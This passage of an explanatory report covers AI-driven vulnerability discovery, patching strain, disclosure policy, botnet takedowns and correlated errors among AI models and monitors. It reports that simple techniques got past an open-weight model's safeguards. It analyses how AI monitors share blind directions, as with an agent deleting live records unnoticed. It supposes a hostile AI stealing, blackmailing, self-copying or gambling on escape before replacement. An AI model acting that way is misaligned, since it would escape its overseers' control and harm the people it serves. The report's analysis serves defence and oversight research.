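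Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws aren't very useful to attackers. It could also mean that coordinated disclosure worked and users installed the patches in time, or that attackers haven't yet had time to exploit flaws that became public only recently. A comparison a year from now would be more informative.

The extra flaws have also strained the public records. A CVE entry can be only a few lines long, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds severity scores and a list of affected products in its National Vulnerability Database. A hospital's scanning software can then match the flaw to the hospital's machines. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to do this for every entry. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are already using and to flaws in software that federal agencies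 use or in other critical software. The hospital's appointment software might fall into none of these groups, so the hospital's scanner could miss that software's next flaw even if the flaw has a CVE number.

Defenders in every country use CVE numbers, so they have all been relying on one contract between MITRE and the US government. The CVE program nearly ran out of money in April 2025, when that contract was about to expire and CISA extended it at the last minute. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about security research, reports a proposal to establish the program in law within CISA, with a 15-member board to set its policy. The newsletter had earlier reported that Congress gave the program a protected budget line in January.

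Large companies are fixing flaws quickly. Microsoft patched more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft can do this because it has paid engineers and controls its own code. It also combines the patches into larger updates, so a hospital doesn't have to install 1,400 of them separately. But a combined update changes far more code than a single patch, which makes it harder to test.

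### Outages from hurried patching

Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI didn't cause its outage. But the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to its work patching flaws that AI had found. This is only one confirmed case, but there is good reason to expect more.

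Suppose a break-in would cost a hospital $5 million, and an untested update has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000. Installing the update untested has an expected cost of $2,000. Testing it first takes three days. If the chance of a break-in through the flaw is 0.01 percent a day, waiting three days has an expected cost of $1,500, so the hospital should test. If AI raises the chance to 0.1 percent a day, waiting has an expected cost of $15,000, so the hospital should install the update without testing. This would be the right choice even though about one update in 50 would cause an outage, which might look careless from the outside.

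An outage in an intensive care unit can harm patients, so hospitals can't apply the same rule to every machine. While they test an update, they can block outside connections to the machine or switch off the feature that contains the flaw. Silvanovich expects software companies to do more of this too, for example by temporarily disabling part of a program. This is one reason Project Zero no longer makes publication depend on whether it and the company agree that a flaw is fixed.

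### Reporting duties in Europe

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Companies send these reports to national response teams through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

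This reverses coordinated disclosure, because the software's maker must tell the authorities even if it has no patch yet. That makes sense for a flaw already under attack, since the national team can warn hospitals to disconnect the affected product without telling the attackers anything new. The duty doesn't apply to flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, so it won't reduce most of the Glasswing backlog. But as AI shortens the time between a patch and the first attack, more flaws will fall under the 24-hour rule.

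### A head start for selected defenders

Glasswing also tested staged access, which means giving a powerful model to selected defenders before everyone else. About 50 organizations had Mythos Preview in April, and in the first month the initial partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join.

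The case for doing this is strongest when the partners make widely used software, because their repairs, like Mozilla's, also protect people who never get access to the model. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which extended some of this benefit to organizations that would never have qualified as partners. Its published findings include a flaw in DHIS2, free software that health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their records.

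But a head start helps defenders only as much as they can fix before it ends. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They had tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, whose earlier model had helped Hugging Face. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. In a direct comparison in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

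The head start therefore lasted about five months at most. It may have been much shorter, since the UK's AI Security Institute had already found that a commercially available model was comparably capable. On September 8, shortly after GLM-5.3 came out, the ledger listed 202 open-source flaws as fixed. The partners probably fixed many more in their own products, but few besides Mozilla have published numbers, so it's hard to say how much the delay improved security.

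The spread of the capability hasn't yet led to an obvious disaster. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarizes, pointed out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Lambert considers this evidence against banning open models, but it's weak evidence, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used, as Hugging Face found in July, and because a month is a short time to plan, carry out and discover an attack. It does count against the prediction that the release would immediately cause visible damage.

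Staged access disadvantages the organizations it leaves out. The partners that Anthropic named in April were large American organizations. A German hospital group or a Kenyan bank that had written its own software could not use Mythos Preview to check it, and no partner was going to check it for them. When the attackers caught up, these organizations still had the same unfixed flaws and had fewer months of practice than their American counterparts. Anthropic could have reduced this disadvantage by reserving some places for national response teams, which could scan software for the many small organizations in their countries.

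Giving defenders a head start seems worthwhile when the model is clearly ahead of anything attackers can get and the recipients can repair software that others depend on. Continuing to extend it makes less sense once similar models are on sale. The shortage of people to check and fix flaws limited Glasswing's benefit more than the number of partners did, so another hundred partners searching the same open-source libraries would have lengthened the queue of unfixed flaws.

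### Reports that come with a patch

The obvious way to speed up repair is to send maintainers a finished patch along with the report. This already works well inside companies. Users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release, or about 700 a week. That is roughly 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers patched flaws that Anthropic reported. Anthropic says this is because its customers were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

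This suggests that writing the patch isn't the main difficulty. A volunteer maintainer who receives one from a stranger has to understand it, check that it removes the flaw and make sure it doesn't break the software for users the stranger has never heard of. A useful report would therefore include, along with the patch, a small program that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one, and the results of the project's existing tests. The maintainer could rerun the program and the tests in a few minutes and spend the rest of the time judging the patch.

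Ratings have to be reliable too. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers put only 51.3 percent in those categories. If nearly every finding is rated urgent, the ratings don't help maintainers decide what to fix first. KIberblick's own team checks each finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It reports that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's. The sample is very small and the figure is self-reported, but it fits the complaint that maintainers get too many reports of uncertain value.

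Under Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, maintainers can now choose to receive reports as soon as a model produces them, without waiting for a human check. Anthropic recommends this only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For other projects, it promises to agree on a pace before sending a large number of reports. A slower pace protects volunteers from exhaustion, but it also leaves more flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue.

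### Paid maintainers and shared triage

Volunteers could do more if someone paid them. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, has announced $12.5 million in grants from large companies for open-source security. If an experienced engineer costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for 83 engineers for one year, or one for about every eight of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list. This would help considerably, though flaws will continue to appear after the year ends. Some maintainers have other jobs and don't want a second one, so the money may have to pay for helpers they trust.

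Another approach is for a shared team to sort the reports before they reach the maintainers. Suppose five AI companies each find the same 100 flaws in one project, and checking a report takes two hours. The maintainers would spend 1,000 hours on the reports, about half a year of full-time work for one person. If the shared team merged the duplicates first, the maintainers would spend 200 hours.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched such a team, called Akrites, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other large companies. Akrites is supposed to work with maintainers on repairs and use a single process for disclosing flaws. It will also act as a maintainer of last resort for important projects that no longer have an active maintainer. JPMorganChase, one of the founders, wants the group to measure success by how many patches organizations install instead of how many it publishes.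 That would be a better measure than any on Anthropic's dashboard, but someone would have to collect the data from thousands of organizations.

A shared team saves effort only if most people who find flaws use it. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* points out that the security company Chainguard, which also joined Akrites, had announced a coalition with a similar purpose, called Athena, less than two weeks before. Linux distributors already share unpublished flaws through a private mailing list, and the US government has had GOLD EAGLE since July. A researcher who finds a flaw now has to choose where to send it, and two of these groups may ask the same volunteer for different fixes.

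### Automatic updates

None of these remedies helps a hospital that doesn't install the patch. Browsers and phones mostly avoid this problem by updating automatically, so Mozilla's 271 fixes could reach many people without any action on their part. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many products to turn on automatic security updates by default where practical, and generally to provide updates for at least five years.

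An automatic update can also spread a mistake to every machine at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone operations. Companies can limit the damage by sending an update to a small share of machines first. For example, updating 1 percent of 100,000 machines first would confine a bad update to 1,000 of them.

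The other 99,000 remain exposed, and an attacker can get the patch from one of the first 1,000 and study it. If the first stage lasts a week, an attacker with a capable model has plenty of time to use what it learns. A first stage of a few hours may be long enough to notice that machines are crashing, but not that one hospital's laboratory results have stopped arriving. Software companies could give the update early to machines that are easy to attack and easy to restart, such as public web servers. A ventilator should wait until others have tried the update, and should be kept on a network that can't be reached from the internet in the meantime.

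## Who acts once an attack is recognized

A hospital can patch its own machines without asking anyone. Stopping the gang that exploits the flaw is harder, because the server the gang uses may be in another country and may belong to someone who doesn't know the gang is using it.

Once several hospitals know they face the same gang, each can protect itself, a provider can cut off the gang's accounts or servers, or a group of organizations can act together. Self-protection needs the least authority because a hospital controls its own network. It can block an address, cancel stolen passwords or disconnect an infected machine. It still has to decide, preferably before an attack, who on the night shift may switch off the laboratory system.

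A provider might be the cloud company that rents the gang a server, the bank that holds its money or the AI company whose model it uses. Its contract normally lets it suspend customers who break the rules, so it can often act without a court order. But it can cut off only its own customers, and the gang may have accounts elsewhere. Joint action is necessary when an attack depends on many providers in many countries. The group usually has no legal power of its own, so each member has to use the authority it already has.

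### Why victims may not strike back

A hospital cannot legally break into the gang's server to delete the stolen files. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission, with no exception for victims. Many other countries have similar laws. The 2015 information-sharing act protects some defensive measures, but not those that break into or seriously harm another party's system.

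A victim that strikes back may hit another victim, because attackers often work from machines they have taken over. If Hugging Face had struck back in July at the computers attacking it, it might have hit a system belonging to one of Modal's customers, which was also a victim.

Police can enter such machines if a judge agrees. Since 2016, U.S. federal rules have allowed a single judge to issue a warrant covering infected computers in many districts. In November 2026, with court authorization, American authorities and their partners removed Gootloader, a program that gives ransomware gangs a way into computers, from more than 100 servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and contributed to ransomware attacks that cost at least 44 American victims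 about $28.8 million.

Private companies may soon do more of this work. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to authorize vetted companies to spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal hackers under federal oversight, according to the law firm Cooley's alert *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). SC Media's *Trump allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against criminals* (2026) lists the main conditions. A company must put up $1 million, which it can lose if it violates its contract. It may not carry out operations that kill or seriously injure anyone, and the Justice Department must authorize any that involve US residents. The program excludes groups directly linked to foreign governments.

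In *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, Larson (2026) found the memorandum thin on details. In *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, Coker (2026) reported warnings that companies might blame the wrong party or escalate a conflict. The July intrusion shows how easily a company could blame the wrong party. Hugging Face couldn't tell for a week who had attacked it, and the attack turned out to come from a test by an American company, which the program isn't meant to target.

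### The Conficker Working Group

The fight against Conficker is a well-documented case of joint action by organizations that nobody had put in charge. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. It appeared in November 2008 and used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched weeks earlier. It added each infected computer to a botnet, a network of machines controlled by whoever infected them.

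Each machine computed a new list of 250 internet domain names every day and tried to contact them to get its orders. Both the worm's author and the researchers who took the program apart could compute the list, but the author needed to register only one of the names, while the researchers had to block every one.

At first, a company called Support Intelligence registered the names at its own expense. It couldn't keep this up, so on February 3, 2009, Microsoft, the FBI, security researchers and the registries that run domains such as .com and .info met in Atlanta. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, also took part.

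*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how the defenders divided the work. Malware researchers produced daily lists of domain names, registries blocked those names, and ICANN put people in touch. Others ran sinkholes, which are servers that infected machines contact instead of the attacker's server, so that defenders can count and locate the machines. Georgia Tech stored the data because competing companies accepted a university as neutral.

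The group had no legal powers. Each registry relied on its control over its own domains, and ICANN waived fees and contract terms that would have hindered the work. Some national registries refused to block names without a court order. Because the list changed daily, even one day's delay could let the author use a name that had not been blocked.

In February the author released a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .in). If the group blocked 99.99 percent of the 50,000, five would still be open. Each machine tried only 500 of the names, so one open name would reach about 1 percent of the machines that day, or 10,000 out of a million. But those machines could pass the new orders to others, because this version also let infected computers communicate directly.

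The group had less than three weeks to enlist registries around the world, and it blocked all the names on April 1, the day the new version began using its longer list. But it had missed at least two names in March through human error, and nearly a million machines had upgraded to the new version. On April 8 the author used the direct connections to install fake security software, which blocking names could not have prevented.

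The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the Department of Homeland Security, reports that nearly all the group members interviewed thought they had kept Conficker's author from controlling the botnet. That is plausible, but the review relies heavily on 15 interviews with members, and nobody knows what the author would have done if they hadn't interfered.

The members judged the cleanup much more harshly, and one called it an "absolute failure". About seven million computers were still infected in October 2009. Registries could block names but couldn't remove the worm from infected computers, and the group had no systematic way to reach the owners through their internet providers. It also couldn't give orders to its volunteers, many of whom had other full-time jobs. Some members thought two or three paid staff might have caught the names the group missed. Nobody had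 identified the worm's author when the review came out.

### The Sality takedown

On August 31, 2026, a group that included police from the start dismantled another botnet, Sality. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices since 2003 and that law enforcement agencies had been working on it since 2017.

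Machines infected with Sality passed instructions to each other, so there was no central server for police to seize. Each machine kept a list of well-connected machines called super peers, which it checked every 40 minutes. It accepted any machine that gave the right response, no matter who ran it. The security company CrowdStrike therefore joined the network, made infected computers drop the real super peers from their lists, and put its own sinkholes there instead. This cut off more than 15,000 computers from Sality's operator, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026).

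Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania took action against domains linked to the botnet. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation, which had set up the Conficker group's mailing list, began working with internet providers to find the owners of infected machines.

The governments could seize domains under their own laws. CrowdStrike changed lists on thousands of other people's computers, and its authority to do that is less clear. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* calls the takedown a joint operation but gives no legal basis for CrowdStrike's part. The August memorandum probably wasn't the basis, since it allowed 60 days to develop the program's procedures and only 19 had passed.

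As with Conficker, defenders cut the operator's communications but left most of the cleanup to the computers' owners. For about eight years, Sality had mainly installed a program that detects when the user copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the thief's. Where that program is still running, payments may still go to the thief. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that authorities announced no arrests and that the operator may try to rebuild.

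Joint action also depends on timing. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports that on May 26, CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver simultaneously cut all four channels through which the Glassworm botnet received orders. If one channel had stayed open, the operators might have used it to send the infected machines to new servers. If four partners each have an independent 95 percent chance of acting on time, the chance that all four will is only 81 percent.

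### Defending agents that learn to communicate

People took weeks to organize the response to Conficker and years to take down Sality. AI defenders would have to coordinate much faster against agents that share stolen credentials within half an hour.

*Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) tested this in a simulated company network. Each section of the network had its own defending agent, which could see only that section. A scripted attacker tried to reach a server that provided an essential service. The defenders could inspect machines, remove malicious processes, restore machines or block traffic. They could also send each other one-bit messages, which could convey little more than "look now".

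The agents began by acting and sending messages at random, and learned from penalties over millions of turns. The penalty was 0.1 points for losing an ordinary user's machine, 10 for losing the essential server, and usually between 0.5 and 1 for an unnecessary or disruptive defensive action. The researchers compared these agents with others trained by QMIX, an established method that uses information about the whole network. In the main tests, the monitoring software detected only half of the threats.

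| Average penalty (lower is better) | Communicating agents | QMIX agents |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Small network with an ordinary user | 18.4 | 32.7 |
| Large network | 26.4 | 43.4 |

Communicating agents reduced the penalties by 39 to 54 percent. They also coped better with false alarms set off by the ordinary user's harmless activity. Longer messages did not improve results further.

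It's less clear how much of this gain came from communication itself. In simpler tests, the communicating agents did slightly worse than the QMIX agents until the researchers added a rule letting any agent that received a message inspect its machines, even if it had detected nothing. That rule also applied in the main tests and may account for much of the gain. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to run the same agents with messages switched off.

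The defenders also trained together, shared a goal and never received a false message from an impostor. A hospital that gets a "look now" message from a stranger has to decide whether to believe it. *When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that coordination among attacking agents contributed more to their success than model capability, but it didn't test the agents against active defenders.

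### Automatic action and human approval

Software can respond in seconds only if people have already decided what it may do. If an alarm is right one time in five, and waiting half an hour for a person to respond adds $300,000 to the cost of a real attack, waiting costs $60,000 on average. If disconnecting a billing server by mistake costs $10,000, automatic action costs $8,000 on average, so the software should disconnect the server immediately. That average rises to $800,000 for a machine that runs intensive-care monitors, if a mistake there would cost $1 million, so a person should decide.

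This calculation is for one hospital. If thousands of hospitals follow the same automatic rule, a single mistake can disconnect them all at once, and then they can't send patients to each other.

CrowdStrike, which later led the technical work against Sality, made a mistake on this scale on July 19, 2024, when it released an update meant to help its software recognize new attack techniques. The update relied on 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had approved the update because of a separate bug.

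The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already reached the 8.5 million computers that crashed. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but staff had to repair many of them by hand because the computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses.

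Much like a fast shared warning, the faulty CrowdStrike update went to everyone at once and took effect without approval from anyone at the hospitals. Requiring each hospital's staff to approve it probably wouldn't have helped, because they had no easy way to see the fault. A staged release would have exposed it, and CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages.

Human approval also becomes less useful when people have to give it too often. Someone who gets 200 requests a night will soon start approving them without reading them. It may be better for people to set limits in advance. For example, a hospital could let software disconnect up to 5 percent of its machines for an hour, but never equipment that keeps patients alive. After the hour, a person would have to renew the decision. These limits reduce the damage from a false alarm, but an attacker who quickly infects 20 percent of the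 machines will get past the automatic defense.

### Whether defense requires control

Some people who write about AI risk doubt that defenders can safely wait for an attack before responding. An AI guarding a house can lock the doors, but a capable attacker might cut off the electricity from miles away or use a weapon the guard has never seen. To prevent this, the guard would have to monitor and control the power station, the places where someone could build the weapon, and eventually much of the world.

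Others worry that defenders who obey the law will be too slow. A security company can normally act only on its clients' systems. Police usually have to wait for evidence of a crime and can't act freely abroad, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. A hostile AI could steal money, blackmail people and copy itself onto hacked servers without waiting for anyone's permission. If it could defeat everyone by succeeding in a single field, such as biological weapons, strong defenses in other fields wouldn't help.

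Sality partly supports the worry about speed, since it survived for nine years after police started working on it. But lawful defenders have public funding, warrants and the cooperation of banks and internet companies. The case for controlling much more of the world is strongest for attacks that nobody could survive or reverse. It is weaker for a ransomware attack on 50 hospitals, because other hospitals can still learn from it.

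A defense that could find and shut down any hostile server in the world could also shut down a newspaper or an opposition party. Buterin opposes relying on a central protector partly for this reason. An obedient defending AI would still pose this danger, because it would obey whoever was in charge.

The Conficker group and the registries took down websites without a regulator's oversight, and they occasionally shut down a legitimate one by mistake. The group restored these sites quickly when their owners complained. If AI agents from a dozen companies had blocked a site within seconds, its owner might not have known whom to ask to restore it.

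### Raising the risk of getting caught

Defenders may not need to control attackers if they can make attacking not worth the risk. In 2007 the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied "covert" adversaries, who are willing to cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. Many ransomware gangs may think this way.

A hypothetical gang earns $50,000 from each successful break-in and loses $2 million if caught, and each hospital has a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping an attack. Each attack earns $47,500 on average but carries an expected loss of $100,000, so it isn't worth attempting. If only one detection in ten leads to an arrest or the seizure of the gang's money, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and the gang will continue. Better detection therefore deters attackers like Sality's operator, who is still free, only if somebody can also identify and punish them.

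Different institutions can respond to an attack without a single enforcer. If a gang attacks hospitals, a bank can freeze its money, a cloud company can close its accounts, and courts in several countries can issue warrants. The more hospitals the gang attacks, the more chances there are to catch it. A large gang also has to trust all its members to keep quiet, though AI may weaken this check by replacing accomplices who might have talked.

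Deterrence works poorly against attackers who have little to lose. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might gamble on a small chance of escape. One that could secretly build a devastating weapon might expect nobody to be left to punish it. For ordinary crime, raising the risk of getting caught seems better than creating a global enforcer. Against catastrophic attacks, defenders also need protection that doesn't depend on deterrence, such as air filters installed in advance.

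### Command, federation and peer-to-peer response

Defenders who act together also need to settle who decides what to do. Under a central command, one body decides for everyone. In a federation, members keep their own authority but agree in advance what each will do when certain evidence appears. In a peer-to-peer response, defenders share what they know and each decides alone. The comparison below is a judgment based on a few cases, none of which tested the three arrangements against each other.

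| | Speed | Accountability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central command | Fast once the center decides | Clear, if members can challenge the center | One mistake affects everyone |
| Federation with agreed triggers | Fast for attacks it has planned for | Members answer for their own actions | An attack fits no trigger, or a member doesn't act |
| Peer-to-peer response | Quick to start but uneven | Hard to tell who is responsible | False warnings spread, and some members do nothing |

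China's response to Conficker shows both the speed and the danger of central command. Once its authorities decided to help, they easily shut down all the Chinese domains on the list. Some analysts say they also took over names that other people had registered, without checking them first.

Sality, a criminal peer-to-peer network, survived for decades because it had no center to attack. But it could not verify its members or remove CrowdStrike's impostors, so a peer-to-peer defense would need a reliable way to do both.

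The Conficker group's members recommended both a leadership team with a formal way of making decisions and consensus without a hierarchy. A federation probably comes closest to combining the two. After Conficker, ICANN created a fast procedure for giving a registry an exemption from its contract to deal with a security threat, even if the registry has already acted. The registry still decides what to do with its own domains, but it no longer has to negotiate an exception from scratch during an attack.

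A group of hospitals could similarly agree to block an address for an hour if three members independently report it. The government's 2025 playbook for AI incidents, which relies on voluntary reporting, could include such triggers. For attacks that nobody has planned for, the hospitals would also need an up-to-date list of people who can make decisions at any hour. Piscitello reports that some of ICANN's contact details for registries were wrong or led to people who had no authority to act.

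## How an attacker can exploit the shared system

In the August 2026 operation against the Sality botnet, CrowdStrike joined the network and replaced the contacts on members' lists with its own servers. An attacker could try something similar with a group of hospitals that share warnings. It could send them false reports, or join the group to read what the others share. It could also look for an attack that the whole group misses, which may not require any contact with the group.

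### Shared blind spots

A shared blind spot is an attack that many defenders miss together because they rely on the same model, software or data. Suppose n hospitals each estimate how dangerous a program is and then average their estimates. If their errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The average is then only as accurate as one from this many independent hospitals:

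n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.2, 100 hospitals count as about 5. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 here.

This formula applies to averages. If the group acts whenever any one hospital raises an alarm, it misses an attack only when every hospital misses it. Suppose each hospital's detector catches 10 percent of one kind of attack and none of another, and the two kinds are equally common, so each hospital catches 5 percent of attacks overall. Together, a hundred hospitals catch nearly all attacks of the first kind and none of the second, or 50 percent in total. If their detectors had been independent, they would have caught 99.4 percent.

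The correlation between any two hospitals in this example is only about 0.05, which would look harmless in a test. But once an attacker learns which kind of attack the detector never notices, it will use only that kind, and none of the 100 hospitals will catch it.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Hospitals could try to avoid this by using different AI models, but different models often make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had AI agents bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. Going from 5 copies of a model to 40 did not make the group more accurate. The researchers traced much of the correlation between the agents' mistakes to the stage of training that teaches models to give answers people prefer. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation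 from 0.56 to 0.80.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured correlations between 15 models on rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) did the same for three models' forecasts. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for ten models in each case.

| Task | Correlation of errors | Ten models count as |
|---|---|---|
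| Misconceptions, copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Misconceptions, different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Rough estimates, different models | about 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Forecasts, different models | 0.77 | 1.3 |

None of these tasks involves detecting attacks. The first two rows come from small models, and questions about popular misconceptions probably make models look more alike than they are. But larger models may not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The most accurate models, which a hospital would most like to buy, may therefore be the most alike.

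Voting doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. Defenders could therefore investigate whenever any model raises an alarm, but they would then also have to investigate every model's false alarms.

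There is less evidence from security itself, but it is consistent with this. *QuiLL* (2025) found that models detected largely the same known vulnerabilities and that none of them could correctly explain certain others. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) also found flaws that every model missed and harmless code that every model flagged. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models wrongly reported a database vulnerability in a mock piece of code in all 25 runs, so an analyst could not have caught the error by running the check again.

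In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found some benefit from variety. They had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program, using different models and programming languages, and ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent. Even so, letting three versions vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, a problem that using a different model wouldn't fix.

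### Monitors with the same blind direction

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines how correlated errors would affect AI monitors that watch AI agents in finance. If the monitors' errors have correlation r, averaging their readings cannot reduce the variance below r times that of a single monitor. This limit slows detection but doesn't prevent it.

Monitors can also share a blind direction, meaning a kind of change that none of them can observe. Suppose several monitors count how many files an agent deletes, but none checks which files. The agent can then delete its usual number of files from a bank's live records instead of a test folder, and adding a thousand more such monitors would not detect the change. Monitors could share a blind direction because they use the same foundation model or read the same market data feed.

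The limit on averaging follows arithmetically from correlated errors, but Nagaraj and Lee assume the size of the correlation. The result about blind directions assumes that risk evolves linearly and that misconduct shifts the average of the monitors' measurements but not their variance. All the numbers are illustrative, and the simulations test the formulas rather than real banks.

Their most striking conclusion is that no amount of monitoring can lower the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. This follows almost directly from two assumptions, that the catastrophic action is instantaneous and that nothing the monitors do affects how likely it is. They acknowledge that monitoring could help if the action took time to become final. A bank that holds large payments for an hour before sending them gives its monitors that time.

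### Common tools and varied tools

Using common tools makes coordination easier. Hospitals with the same detector can exchange rules without translating them and train their staff together, and the supplier can fix a blind spot for everyone with one update. Using different detectors makes it less likely that they all miss the same attack. Suppose detector A misses 10 percent of attacks. A second copy of A would catch nothing more. Detector B misses 20 percent, but if its misses are independent of A's, only 2 percent of attacks get past both. Even if B misses half of the attacks that A misses, only 5 percent get past both. However, a hospital that adds B needs a second contract and more training, and has to handle two sets of false alarms.

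Choosing a different supplier may not make the detectors different enough. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that different companies train their models on much of the same public code. The paper considers one AI that writes software and another that checks it. If b is the chance that the writer introduces a flaw in a given task and t is the chance that the checker misses it, the average chance that a flaw gets through is:

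E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Suppose the writer introduces flaws in 10 percent of tasks on average and the checker misses 20 percent of flaws. If their errors are unrelated, flaws get through in 2 percent of tasks. But suppose half the tasks are hard for both, with rates of 18 and 36 percent, and the other half are easy, with rates of 2 and 4 percent. The averages are the same, but flaws now get through in 3.3 percent of tasks.

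To measure this, Ghanem suggests comparing how often the checker misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. Ghanem also recommends adding tools that work differently, such as scanners with fixed rules and mathematical proofs, for the kinds of flaw they cover. In the Snyk benchmark, language models and a conventional scanner caught different flaws, which supports this recommendation, although Snyk sells the scanner.

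A sharing body could run such tests for its members and recommend pairs of detectors that rarely miss the same attacks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) suggests an easier way to choose the models, by comparing their outputs. Among 38 models, those in groups chosen this way gave the same wrong answer less often. Hospitals could then use different detectors but keep a common format for warnings, which would preserve much of the benefit of both approaches.

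### Reports that waste defenders' time

A false report takes little effort to send and much more to check. Daniel Stenberg's posts, including *The pressure*, describe how this affected the small team behind his curl project. In earlier years, more than 15 percent of the reports curl received were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 this fell below 5 percent, partly because people were submitting AI-generated reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist, and the maintainers had to read at least 20 reports for each real vulnerability. Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026, after the program had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

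The reports improved soon afterward. The share of reports that were confirmed returned to about 15 or 16 percent, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of one of Stenberg's posts. By April, curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports", according to Stenberg, quoted in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the invented reports were practically gone.

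But the maintainers had more work than before. Reports were arriving at more than one a day, about twice the 2025 rate. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Accurate reports about trivial problems can therefore take up as much of a team's time as false ones, and they are harder to filter out.

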